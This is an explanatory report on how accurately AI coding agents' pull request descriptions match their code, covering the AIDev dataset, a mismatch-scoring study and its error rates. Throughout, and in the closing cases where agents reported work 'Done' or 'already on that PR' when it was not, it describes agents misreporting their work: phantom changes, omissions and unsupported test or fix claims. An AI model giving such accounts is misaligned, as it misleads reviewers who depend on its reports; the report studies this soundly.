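# How accurately coding agents describe their own pull requests

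## What is an agent's pull request, and what would make its description accurate?

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent and Anthropic's Claude Code are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit code changes with little human help. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, agents submit their work as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a title and a description, that a project's maintainers can accept or close. The agent usually writes the description as well as the code, so a reviewer starts from the agent's account of its work. That account may list a change that is not in the code, or leave out one that is. It may also report tests that were never run or a fix that does not work.

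### From a task to a pull request

In an invented example, a user of a program that downloads weather reports opens an issue (a public note on the project's page) to report that the program crashes when the weather server is slow. A maintainer assigns the issue to a coding agent, which reads the project's files, edits two of them and saves the edits as a commit. The developer Simon Willison (2026) defines a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes with a message and an author. The commit is on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so the main version doesn't change. The agent then opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the branch into the main version.

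GitHub displays the diff, the line-by-line record of what the pull request adds (plus signs) and removes (minus signs). In shortened form:

```
fetch.py
- TIMEOUT = 10
+ TIMEOUT = 30

- return download(url, TIMEOUT)
+ for attempt in range(3):
+     try:
+         return download(url, TIMEOUT)
+     except ConnectionRefusedError:
+         continue

test_fetch.py
+ def test_tries_again_after_refused_connection():
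+     ...
```

The agent's description reads: "Tries each download up to three times. Adds a test for this. Updates the README. All tests pass. Fixes the crash on slow servers." (The README is the file that introduces a project to newcomers.)

Opening the pull request starts the project's continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on each pull request and produce a log. A maintainer then reviews the pull request by reading it, commenting, and either approving it or asking for changes.

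Real cases follow the same path. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes one in which Copilot took an assigned issue, wrote a patch and submitted it with a detailed description. When a human reviewer commented, Copilot added a follow-up commit and replied. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which a developer asked Claude Code to make some code easier to read. Claude Code analysed the files, moved parts of the code into helper functions and opened a pull request with a description it had written, which included the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". Agents start work in different ways. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers assign issues to Copilot, while developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code from a terminal, an editor or another program. Devin takes requests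 through a web page or the chat service Slack and can also pick tasks itself.

Follow-up commits make accuracy harder to check. Each one changes the diff, but the description stays the same unless somebody edits it, so a description that was accurate when the pull request was opened can be wrong by the time of merging.

### Four questions about accuracy

"Is this description accurate?" bundles together four questions, and they need different evidence.

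| Question | Evidence that settles it | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Is each claimed change in the diff? | The diff | No: the diff has no README update |
| Is each significant change in the description? | The diff | No: the description omits the longer timeout |
| Did the reported events, such as test runs, happen? | The CI log or the session record | Open until someone looks |
| Does the code have the claimed effect? | Running the code | Only in part |

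The README update is a phantom change, one that the description claims but the diff does not contain. The timeout change, which the description leaves out, is a case of understated scope. Anyone who can read code can find both by comparing the description with the diff, but some judgement is still needed. A reader cannot confirm or refute "improves readability" from the diff, and nobody expects a description to list every renamed variable. The timeout change is significant enough to mention because users may now wait 30 seconds for a failure that used to arrive after 10.

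A diff shows code changes but not test runs, so it can't confirm the sentence "All tests pass." The CI log shows whether the tests pass on the project's servers. They may pass there even if the agent never ran them, so checking whether it ran them before writing the sentence requires the session record, the log of the agent's messages, commands, outputs and edits.

Pull requests seldom include a record of the agent's session, though this has begun to change. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes a tool from the company Entire that stores the prompts, the transcript and the agent's tool calls with each commit the agent makes. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) publishes a dataset of session logs from the agent that GitHub runs on its own servers.

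The claim to have fixed the crash is the hardest to check, because the result depends on which conditions the tester tries. The new code tries again only after a refused connection, so it does not retry when a slow server fails to answer in time. If the server takes 20 seconds to reply, the old program crashes and the new one works, but only because of the longer timeout that the description leaves out. If the server takes 40 seconds, both versions crash.

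Passing CI does not show that the description is accurate either. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns reviewers about code that compiles, passes every test and is still wrong, and advises them to require a new test that fails on the old code. In the weather example, the agent's new test would meet that requirement because the old program crashes on a refused connection, but it tests for a different fault from the one the user reported.

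A study that compares descriptions with diffs can therefore detect only phantom changes and omissions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports a serious mismatch in 1.7% of agent pull requests, but this figure doesn't show how many of the remaining descriptions falsely report a test run or claim a fix that doesn't work.

### Why reviewers lean on the description

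There are too many pull requests for a careful reviewer to pursue all four questions for each one. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Turing Post that agents opened about 17 million pull requests in March 2026. The podcast AI & I gives the same figure for that month on the page for its interview with Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer. (Treude and Baltes date the figure to June 2026, when the news article they cite was published.) In October GitHub put the number of merged pull requests, from people and agents together, at 220 million a month. Willison says that is three times the level of less than a year before.

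Agent pull requests often get little review. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who had reviewed them. The reviewer was usually one developer working alone, according to Help Net Security's summary, *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found a formal review on only 24.2% of the agent pull requests in its main dataset, and a review or comment from any account other than the author's on 39.7%.

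These counts are not direct evidence that reviewers read the description instead of the diff. But a reviewer with a queue of pull requests needs some way to decide what to read closely, and the description is the obvious one. Unlike a commit message, it can also cover several commits at once.

### AIDev, the main collection

Most large studies of the subject draw on AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from five agents, collected up to 22 June 2025. By 1 August, the dataset contained 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (a repository stores a project's code and its history).

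GitHub has no general field that marks a pull request as an agent's work, so Li and colleagues searched for traces that each agent leaves. Devin has its own bot account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor give their branches recognisable names. The researchers also checked the account name for Copilot. Claude Code adds a line that names it as co-author. Siddiq and colleagues also list labels that agent platforms attach to pull requests.

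| Agent | Trace used in the search | All repositories, to 22 June 2025 | Curated subset, to 30 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting "codex/" | 411,621 | 21,799 |
| Devin | Bot account | 24,893 | 4,827 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting "copilot/", account name | 16,531 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting "cursor/" | 1,981 | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 | 459 |

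The curated subset holds 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). AIDev stores the title, description and some basic facts for every pull request in the full collection, but it includes diffs, commits, reviews and comments only for the curated subset, so studies that compare descriptions with code mostly start there. The subset has 88,576 commits, an average of between two and three per pull request. AIDev's tables include neither CI logs nor session records, so checking a claim about tests requires other sources. Li and colleagues listed the consistency of descriptions with code changes among the questions they hoped others would study.

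Codex accounts for 90% of the first release and 65% of the curated subset. When Li and colleagues kept only repositories with at least 500 stars in the first release, Codex's share fell to 38%, slightly below Devin's. An error rate for "agents" in general is therefore largely a rate for Codex, and it can change with the popularity threshold even if no agent behaves differently. Claude Code's share is so small that, as *VeeReview* (2026) points out, a proportional 10% sample of the curated subset would include only 46 of its pull requests.

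Agents are also hard to compare with one another because only 8.3% of the curated repositories received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. A difference between Copilot and Devin may partly reflect differences between the projects that use them. Pull requests from the same repository also tend to resemble each other, so a thousand pull requests from ten projects provide less information than one from each of a thousand projects.

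Searching for traces misses many agent pull requests. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, only Copilot and Devin work from bot accounts. Pull requests from the other three agents appear under the name of the developer who started the agent, and that developer can rename the branch or delete the co-author line. Claude Code's trace is part of the written text, so the sample probably over-represents descriptions that no human has rewritten. Willison (2025) warned that counts of pull requests by autonomous agents would "dramatically" understate Claude Code.

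The other large limitation is the data's age. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that AIDev covers about seven months, ending on 30 July 2025, so every project in it was an early adopter. A later release, which *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) used, extends the curated records to October 2025. Those records contain 71,677 pull requests from six agents in 6,673 repositories, and Codex accounts for 49.6% of the pull requests.

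Claude Code had the fewest pull requests of any agent in AIDev but now opens the most, at least among those an outsider can recognise as an agent's. Amplifying, a site that tracks pull requests bearing an agent's mark, counted an average of 93,703 per weekday from Claude Code between May and October 2026, against an estimated 28,566 from Codex. Its total for all the agents it lists is a little over four million a month, about a quarter of GitHub's own figure for March. Private repositories, which outsiders cannot search, and unmarked pull requests may each explain part of the difference.

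Newer collections will have gaps of their own. Some developers now review changes in their conversation with the agent, which, as Treude and Baltes observe, leaves no comment on any pull request. Projects that turn off pull requests don't appear in new samples at all.

### How researchers score accuracy

Researchers have too many diffs to read by hand (33,596), so they use a program to flag suspicious cases and then check some of them. The program's accuracy is measured by precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the program flags. If a program flags 100 descriptions as mismatched and readers confirm 80, its precision is 80%. If the collection contains 160 mismatches, its recall is 50%.

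In a related task, Siddiq and colleagues searched the curated subset for pull requests about security, using words such as "vulnerability" and "token". They read all 2,598 candidates and kept 1,293, a precision of 49.8%. Some words, including "vulnerability", were right every time, but "patch", "compliance" and "token" were right in only 13% to 37% of cases. Reading the candidates doesn't measure recall, because any security pull requests the search missed are among the other 30,998. Likewise, the number of confirmed flags is only a lower bound on the number of mismatches, and the true number may be much higher.

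Embedding similarity is one way to flag a mismatch. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as vectors a and b, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. This method is best at catching descriptions that are entirely off the subject. "Raises the timeout to 30 seconds" and "lowers the timeout to 30 seconds" share almost every word and will tend to score alike, even though one of them is false.

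An LLM judge is a language model that receives the description, the diff and written instructions, and returns a label or a score. It can catch the difference between "raises" and "lowers", but it makes mistakes, and a second judge is only a partial check. Treude and Baltes had two models from different companies label the documents in their review. The models agreed on 88% of 819 labels, but Treude and Baltes caution that this does not prove the labels correct, since both models could make the same errors.

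## How often do descriptions fail to match the diff?

The largest count of mismatches between agents' descriptions and their diffs comes from *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (January 2026), by Jingzhi Gong of King's College London and three colleagues. They scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents, all dated before August 2025, and flagged 406 (1.7%) as serious mismatches.

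That percentage is the share of pull requests that a simple formula flagged. Gong and colleagues also labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and judging by those labels, the formula missed nearly half of the clear mismatches. A true rate between 2% and 5% fits their data better, though that range still excludes descriptions that are only partly wrong.

### Which pull requests the count covers

Gong and colleagues started from the 33,596 pull requests in the curated AIDev subset. They kept only closed pull requests, whether merged or rejected, from repositories under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which let anyone reuse the code. They also kept only the six most common types of task: features, bug fixes, documentation, tests, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and chores (routine maintenance).

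The filters kept about 77% of Codex's pull requests, 54% of Copilot's and 44% of Cursor's. As a result, Codex's share rose from 65% of the curated subset to 72% of the sample.

At least 88% of the 16,779 Codex pull requests in the mismatch count also closed without a recorded review or comment from anyone other than their creator. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same closed and licence filters to the same subset, then required a review or comment from a second person, which left only 2,002 Codex pull requests. The 1.7% is therefore largely a rate for Codex pull requests that one developer started and nobody else discussed.

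### How the score works

The score s runs from 0 to 1 and combines three signals, each of which also runs from 0 to 1:

```
s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type
```

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the number of lines changed. File type measures whether the pull request changes the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type measures whether the wording fits the task label that AIDev attaches to the pull request. The paper defines each signal about this briefly and gives no formulas. Gong and colleagues gave file type the most weight because it provides the most concrete evidence. For example, if a description mentions new tests but the diff changes no test file, the description doesn't match the diff.

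They flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61. A perfect description scores 1, so a flag requires a loss of more than 0.39.

| What is wrong | Scope | File type | Task type | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File types only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Length only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | No |
| Task wording only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | No |
| Length and task wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
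| Length, and half of the file types | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |

File type is the only signal that can trigger the flag when the other two are perfect, and only if its score is very low (below 0.025).

An omission alone can't trigger the flag. A description that leaves out a large change may be too short for the diff and lose up to 0.30 for scope. It loses nothing for file type, because that signal covers only the files the description mentions, so the score stays at 0.70 or above however important the missing change is.

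In the weather example, the description mentioned a test and a README update, but the diff included only the first of these. Assume the other signals are perfect. If the file-type signal is the share of mentioned file types that the diff contains, it equals 0.5, the score is 0.80, and the formula doesn't flag the description. If a single missing file type reduces the signal to zero, the score is 0.60 and the formula flags it.

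The task-type signal has a different weakness, because it may not check descriptions against the code. For the first AIDev release, Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1-mini label each pull request's task from its title and body. They also used a GPT model to label the curated subset. If that model also worked from the title and body, the signal compares a description with a label derived from the same description. "Fixes the crash" would be labeled "bug fix" and match that label whether or not the diff contains a fix. The signal can still detect vague or unfinished text, which has few words typical of any task.

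The formula does not take into account what the code does. For example, a description could say that the program retries after a timeout when the code retries only after a refused connection. It could still get a perfect score if its length is reasonable, the right files changed and the wording suits a bug fix. An accurate description can also lose points for being short relative to the diff. "Updates dependencies" may fully describe a diff that changes a thousand lines in an automatically generated file, but it is very short for a diff of that size. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score can miss subtle mismatches and penalise short descriptions that are correct.

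The score also can't separate a description that was wrong from the start from one that became wrong when somebody added a commit.

### How well the flags matched human judgement

To test the formula, two authors labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They drew the sample from groups based on agent, task type and score. A purely random sample would have contained very few low scores.

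The two readers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.892, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance.

Gong and colleagues counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned, both for the 1.7% figure and when validating the formula. The description in the weather example has one phantom change and one significant omission, but it reports the retries and the new test correctly. A reader would probably call it partially aligned, and it would then count as aligned.

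The 0.61 threshold was chosen to maximise F1 on the labelled data. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. To check whether the choice was stable, the selection was repeated on five overlapping portions of the data (five-fold cross-validation). The thresholds averaged 0.606, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

That range is narrow, but it includes 0.60, and a threshold of 0.60 would no longer flag a description whose only fault is its file types. It is unclear how much the total depends on this. Gong and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65 and reported that the agents stayed in roughly the same order. They caution that calibrating the threshold on a validation set weakens any claim about absolute rates.

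At a cutoff of 0.61, the formula had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. The paper doesn't report the counts, but only a few whole numbers fit these figures. The smallest are 23 correct flags out of 31 and 23 mismatches found out of 42.

| | Clear mismatch | Aligned or partially aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 550 | 569 |
| Total | 42 | 558 | 600 |

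Another number in the paper supports this reconstruction. After the validation, the authors read 374 more flagged pull requests. With the 31 in the sample, that makes 405, one short of the 406 the formula flagged.

About a quarter of the flags were false alarms, and the formula missed 19 of 42 clear mismatches. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 57% to 86% for precision and 40% to 69% for recall. Precision and recall may also be slightly overstated, because the threshold was tuned on the same labels used to measure them.

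### What the true rate might be

The validation results can be used to estimate roughly how many of the 23,247 pull requests had clear mismatches. Gong and colleagues do not make this estimate, and it depends on assumptions that their data can't confirm.

If 74.2% of the 406 flagged pull requests were flagged correctly, about 301 are clear mismatches, or 1.3% of the whole set.

The formula also missed some mismatches. In the validation sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged pull requests (3.3%) were clear mismatches. If that rate held for all 22,841 unflagged pull requests in the full set, the formula would have missed about 763. Adding these to the mismatches it caught would bring the total to 1,064, or 4.6% of all pull requests. Allowing only for chance variation in the 19 missed cases, the share could be anywhere from 3.4% to 6.4%.

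The 4.6% is probably too high because the sample contained too many low-scoring pull requests. A random sample of 600 would have contained about 10 pull requests flagged for low scores, but this one contained 31. Scores just above the threshold were probably too common as well, and mismatches are more likely there than among near-perfect scores. Sampling by agent would also raise the estimate if it gave extra weight to Copilot and Cursor, which had the highest flag rates.

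A second calculation allows for some of this by assuming that the sample over-represented missed mismatches by the same factor as flagged ones. The formula's recall in the full set would then also be 54.8%, and the 301 correct flags would imply about 550 clear mismatches, or 2.4%. If the sample over-represented missed mismatches by a smaller factor, the rate lies between 2.4% and 4.6%.

Gong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 1.9% for their figure. That interval covers only chance variation in the number of flags, not false alarms or missed mismatches, which create much more uncertainty. Both estimates of the true rate fall outside the interval.

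There is no comparable estimate for partially aligned descriptions. Of the 974 pull requests that were read, 432 (44%) had partially aligned or misaligned descriptions. But the formula had flagged about 405 of the 974, and some were included for that reason, so the 44% is not an estimate for agent pull requests in general.

### Why the embedding method flagged 60%

Gong and colleagues tried another automatic method, an embedding model called Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which flagged 60% of all the pull requests. In the validation sample of 600 pull requests, it flagged roughly 400, including 33 of the 42 clear mismatches (a recall of 0.786). Its precision was 0.083, so about eleven of every twelve flags were false alarms. The 60% figure is therefore not evidence that most descriptions are wrong.

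The embedding model had an F1 of 0.150, hardly better than flagging every pull request as a mismatch. Since 42 of the 600 pull requests were clear mismatches, flagging all 600 would give a precision of 0.07, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.131.

The paper doesn't explain the failure, but a possible reason is that a description is English prose about the purpose of a change, while a diff consists of code, symbols and file paths. The embeddings of an accurate description and its diff can therefore be quite far apart, so a cut-off strict enough to flag mismatches will also flag many accurate descriptions.

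Moving the cut-off would not help much, because a false description that stays on topic scores much like a true one. Much of the remaining variation may come from the agents' different styles. The embedding model flagged 83.5% of Copilot's pull requests, 52.7% of Codex's, and between 74% and 77% for each of the other three agents.

A combined method was also tested, which flagged a pull request only when both the formula and the embedding model flagged it. It flagged 1.4% of the full set. In the validation sample, its precision was 0.760, slightly higher than the formula's, but its recall fell to 0.452 and its F1 to 0.567, against 0.630 for the formula alone. Adding the embedding model removed two of the formula's false alarms and four of its correct flags.

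### Differences between agents

The formula flagged Copilot's pull requests far more often than any other agent's.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 3.2–6.4% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.2–3.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.6–0.9% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 0.2–0.7% |

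Copilot opened 12% of the pull requests but received 58% of the flags. Without Copilot, the overall rate would be 0.8%. If each of the five agents had opened the same number of pull requests, the overall rate would be 3.1%.

Claude Code's rate is based on only two flagged pull requests, so its true rate could be as low as Devin's or several times higher than Codex's. Gong and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. The intervals for the other agents may be too narrow because they are calculated as if every pull request were independent, when a few repositories could account for many of an agent's flags.

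False alarms are unlikely to explain the gap between Copilot and Codex. Even if half of Copilot's flags were wrong and all of Codex's were right, Copilot's rate would still be more than five times as high. Missed mismatches are a bigger concern. The 20-fold difference the paper describes between Copilot and Devin is in flag rates, which leave out missed mismatches. If the formula were equally precise for every agent and 3.3% of each agent's unflagged pull requests were clear mismatches, as in the validation sample, Copilot's true rate would be about 9.5% and Devin's about 3.6%, less than a threefold difference. Under the lower overall estimate of 2.4%, the difference would be between five- and sixfold. Copilot is less accurate than Devin in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on how many mismatches the formula missed for each agent, which nobody has counted.

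Agents also write descriptions of different lengths, which could affect the scope signal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that the median Codex description had 39 words and the median Copilot description 393. A 39-word text is more likely to be too short for a large diff, so even an accurate Codex description may be closer to the threshold. A longer description contains more claims about files, any of which may not match the diff. But length can't be the main explanation for the gap, because Devin had the lowest flag rate and its descriptions in the same study were also long, at 250 words or more. Copilot's mismatches were mostly phantom changes, which suggests a cause in the way it creates pull requests.

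The figures for Copilot and Codex also come from a short period. In the sample that Pinna and colleagues used, Copilot's pull requests begin on 19 May 2025 and Codex's on 16 May, the day OpenAI released it. Devin's begin in December 2024. The data end on 30 July 2025, so a comparison between Copilot and Devin uses about ten weeks of data for Copilot and seven months for Devin.

### Differences between tasks

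Chores had the highest flag rate and documentation and tests the lowest.

| Task | Pull requests | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chore | 600 | 24 | 4.0% |
| Refactoring | 1,553 | 54 | 3.5% |
| Bug fix | 5,319 | 113 | 2.1% |
| Feature | 10,948 | 166 | 1.5% |
| Documentation | 2,815 | 29 | 1.0% |
| Test | 2,012 | 20 | 1.0% |

Some of these differences may arise because the agents do different mixes of tasks. Before Gong and colleagues applied their filters, Copilot opened a quarter of the bug-fix pull requests in the curated subset but 11% of the feature pull requests, according to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). A task that Copilot does often will have a high flag rate even if the task itself has no effect on the rate.

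As a rough check, we can assign every pull request its agent's average flag rate and calculate the rate this predicts for each task. On the unfiltered counts, the predicted rates are 2.9% for bug fixes and 1.8% for features, and the actual rates were 2.1% and 1.5%. Copilot's share of the work is therefore enough to explain why bug fixes had a higher rate than features. It does not explain the rate for chores, which was twice the predicted 2.0%. Documentation had a lower rate than predicted, at 1.0% rather than 1.8% or 1.9%.

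The scoring method may contribute to the high rate for chores. Routine maintenance often changes many lines for a reason that takes one sentence to state. A short, general sentence may lose points for both scope and task type, which together are enough for a flag. The paper does not report precision for each task type, so we can't tell how many of the 24 flags were false alarms of this kind.

The rates for each agent and task rest on even fewer cases. Gong and colleagues flagged 13.7% of Copilot's test pull requests and 13.2% of its refactoring pull requests, its highest rates among the tasks they single out. Only 20 test pull requests were flagged across all five agents, so the 13.7% rests on at most 20 cases. Tests had one of the lowest rates overall, so the average across agents hides Copilot's high rate.

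### Newer data and newer agents

No study appears to have repeated this count on later versions of AIDev or on the agents of 2026, although the data for a partial repeat exist. Li and colleagues released a third version of the dataset in November 2025, and researchers have since used a fifth. But a later version may not contain later pull requests. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) used the fifth version to study how often agents change a program and its server configuration together, but its comparison of agents covers pull requests created in June and July 2025.

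The lack of a repeat study matters most for Claude Code. It is now the most active of the recognisable agents, but the only large study of mismatches included just 220 of its pull requests. Adjusting the 1.7% figure to today's mix of agents would therefore give the most weight to Claude Code's rate, which is the least certain in the table. The agents and the models they run on have also changed since July 2025, so even the well-measured rates for Copilot and Codex may no longer hold.

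A new count could also use an LLM judge, which, unlike the formula, could in principle detect a significant omission in an otherwise accurate description. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether the later of two pull requests fixed the earlier one, in more than 4,700 pairs, based on their titles, descriptions, commit messages and parts of their diffs. When a researcher checked a sample of 100 pairs, 54 of the 60 that the model had labelled as direct fixes were correct, a precision of 90%. Deciding whether a description matches its diff is a different task, so an LLM judge would need its own validation for it, including a measure of recall.

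## Why do some descriptions claim changes that are not in the diff?

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong and colleagues found that the most common kind of mismatch is the phantom change, where the description claims a change that is not in the diff. Phantom changes make up nearly three quarters of Copilot's mismatches. Copilot's agent opened its pull requests before it wrote any code, so many of these descriptions may be abandoned plans rather than false reports of finished work. The evidence favours that explanation for Copilot, but nobody has published a count of the abandoned plans.

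### The eight types of mismatch

The language model GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight types of mismatch. Two annotators refined the list through discussion, then used it to classify by hand all 432 partially aligned or misaligned pull requests among the 974 that the team had read. The paper reports how well the annotators agreed on whether a description matched its diff, but not how well they agreed on the type of mismatch.

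The paper's text discusses three of the types by name. The numbers of cases below are calculated from its percentages.

| Type | What is wrong with the description | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom changes | Claims changes that the diff does not contain | 45.4% | 196 |
| Understated scope | Leaves out significant changes | 22.0% | 95 |
| Placeholder | Generic, template or unfinished text | 18.8% | 81 |
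| The other five types together | Various | 13.8% | 60 |

The way the researchers found the cases probably raised the share of phantom changes. Their formula had flagged about 405 of the 974 pull requests, and it can't flag a description whose only problem is an omission. Understated scope might be more common than phantom changes in a random sample of agent pull requests.

Phantom changes account for 74.0% of Copilot's cases. For Cursor, Devin and Codex, the most common type is understated scope, and Codex has almost as many placeholders. If Copilot's share of the 432 cases matched its share of the formula's flags (58%), about 184 of the 196 phantom changes were Copilot's.

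This type also accounts for 55.0% of the mismatches in test pull requests and 53.5% of those in bug fixes. The test figure is probably based on few cases, since the formula flagged only 20 test pull requests. Copilot did an unusually large share of the bug fixes, which may explain the bug-fix figure.

Any explanation of the 45.4% therefore has to fit Copilot's agent as it worked between May and July 2025.

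### How Copilot's agent produces a description

People usually open a pull request once they have code to show. According to a GitHub guide for new users, Copilot's agent instead opened one after planning its work but before writing or testing any code.

Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* gives a fuller account (Microsoft owns GitHub):

1. A user assigns an issue to Copilot. The agent creates a branch and, within a few seconds, opens a draft pull request, a form that GitHub provides for work that is not ready to merge.
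2. The event "Copilot started work" appears in the pull request's timeline, the list of events on its page.
3. The agent pushes commits to the branch and adds status messages to the body of the pull request.
4. When the agent is done, the event "Copilot finished work" appears and the agent requests a review.

The text of a pull request can change while the agent works. GitHub's Copilot coding agent used to take the user's prompt as the initial title. *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025) announced the end of that practice in October 2025, giving the example of a user who asks for a program that converts one file format to another. Previously, that request would have become the title of a pull request with no code in it.

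According to christosgalano's walkthrough, *What is the GitHub Copilot Coding Agent?*, the pull request description starts as a step-by-step plan, which is visible before the agent changes any files. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025) states that the agent adds a summary of its changes to the description when it finishes its work.

The first commit can also be empty. On 17 November 2025, Copilot's agent made the commit *Initial plan* (2025) in Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. Its message is only "Initial plan", and its page lists no changed files. The same is true of Trusted Firmware's *Initial plan* (2025), which the agent made on 24 October. Both commits are more recent than the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, but they show that a draft can have a plan and a commit without any change to the code.

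Suppose a maintainer assigned the weather program's issue to Copilot, and the agent listed three planned steps in the body: retry failed downloads, add a test and update the README. If the session stopped after the first step, a comparison with the diff would find two phantom changes, even though the agent never claimed to have made either one.

Sessions can stop early for ordinary reasons. GitHub's *Tracking Copilot's sessions* explains how to stop one by hand and lists reasons to do so: the agent is heading in the wrong direction, the user described the task badly, or the project no longer needs the change. GitHub's current troubleshooting page says that a stuck session times out after an hour. If a maintainer then closes the draft pull request, the agent's last status message or plan may remain as the description.

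Such a draft could easily have entered the 2025 count, because the filters Gong and colleagues describe do not remove drafts or empty diffs. Their formula can also easily flag an empty diff, because it contains none of the files a plan might mention.

### Are most phantom changes abandoned drafts?

Gong and colleagues' advice fits this explanation well. They recommend that reviewers check that the diff is not empty and look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and "[Failed]", or stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". They also recommend that people who use agents check that the agent has committed its changes. They would have had little reason to give this advice if the annotators had seen only finished pull requests with false summaries. But they don't report how many of the 432 cases had an empty diff or one of these markers.

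The markers also aren't specific to phantom changes. "I'm starting to work on it" claims no change, so an annotator would probably call it a placeholder. A draft that stopped a minute later but had a detailed plan in its body could count as a phantom change. Abandoned drafts may therefore account for some of the 81 placeholders as well as some of the 196 phantom changes.

Merge rates provide stronger evidence. Maintainers merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests (3.4%), compared with 59.4% of its other pull requests. For Codex, the rates were 62.5% and 87.2%, and for Cursor they were 67.7% and 73.3%. Most of the flagged pull requests from Codex and Cursor were still merged despite their poor descriptions, which suggests that something besides the description was wrong with Copilot's.

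We can use these rates to estimate roughly how many of the 234 flagged pull requests had finished, usable code. If those merged as often as Copilot's other pull requests, the 8 merges would imply about 13. If a mismatch reduced Copilot's merge rate by the same proportion as Codex's, the number would be about 19. Either way, more than 200 of the flagged pull requests probably had little or nothing worth merging.

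We would expect that result if most of these pull requests were abandoned drafts, but it doesn't prove that they were. An agent might instead finish its session, fail to commit its edits and write a summary that describes them as done. Nobody would merge that pull request either, and its description would be false. We can infer from the merge rates that the code was probably missing or unusable, but not whether the description was a plan or a report of finished work.

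### Work that ended up somewhere else

A change can also be missing from the diff because the agent put it in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) documents two such cases from conversations between developers and agents. The agents made the false statements in reports to their users, not in pull request descriptions, but a description with the same mistake would list a change that isn't in the diff.

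In case r6748, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request whose changes conflicted with newer code in the main version. The pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. This did not update the pull request, which was linked to a branch in the contributor's fork.

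The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which also had no effect, and then found that it was using the wrong repository. It connected to the fork and pushed the commit there, which updated the pull request. Checking the pull request's diff would have revealed the problem earlier, but checking the work or the test results would not have, because both were real.

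In case r4055, an agent pushed a fix for a project's release process and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR." The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the new commit was on the branch but not in the pull request or the code that the project had accepted.

These two routes are documented, but how often they occur in pull requests is unknown. Yang and colleagues searched for claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong, so their cases can't be used to estimate a rate.

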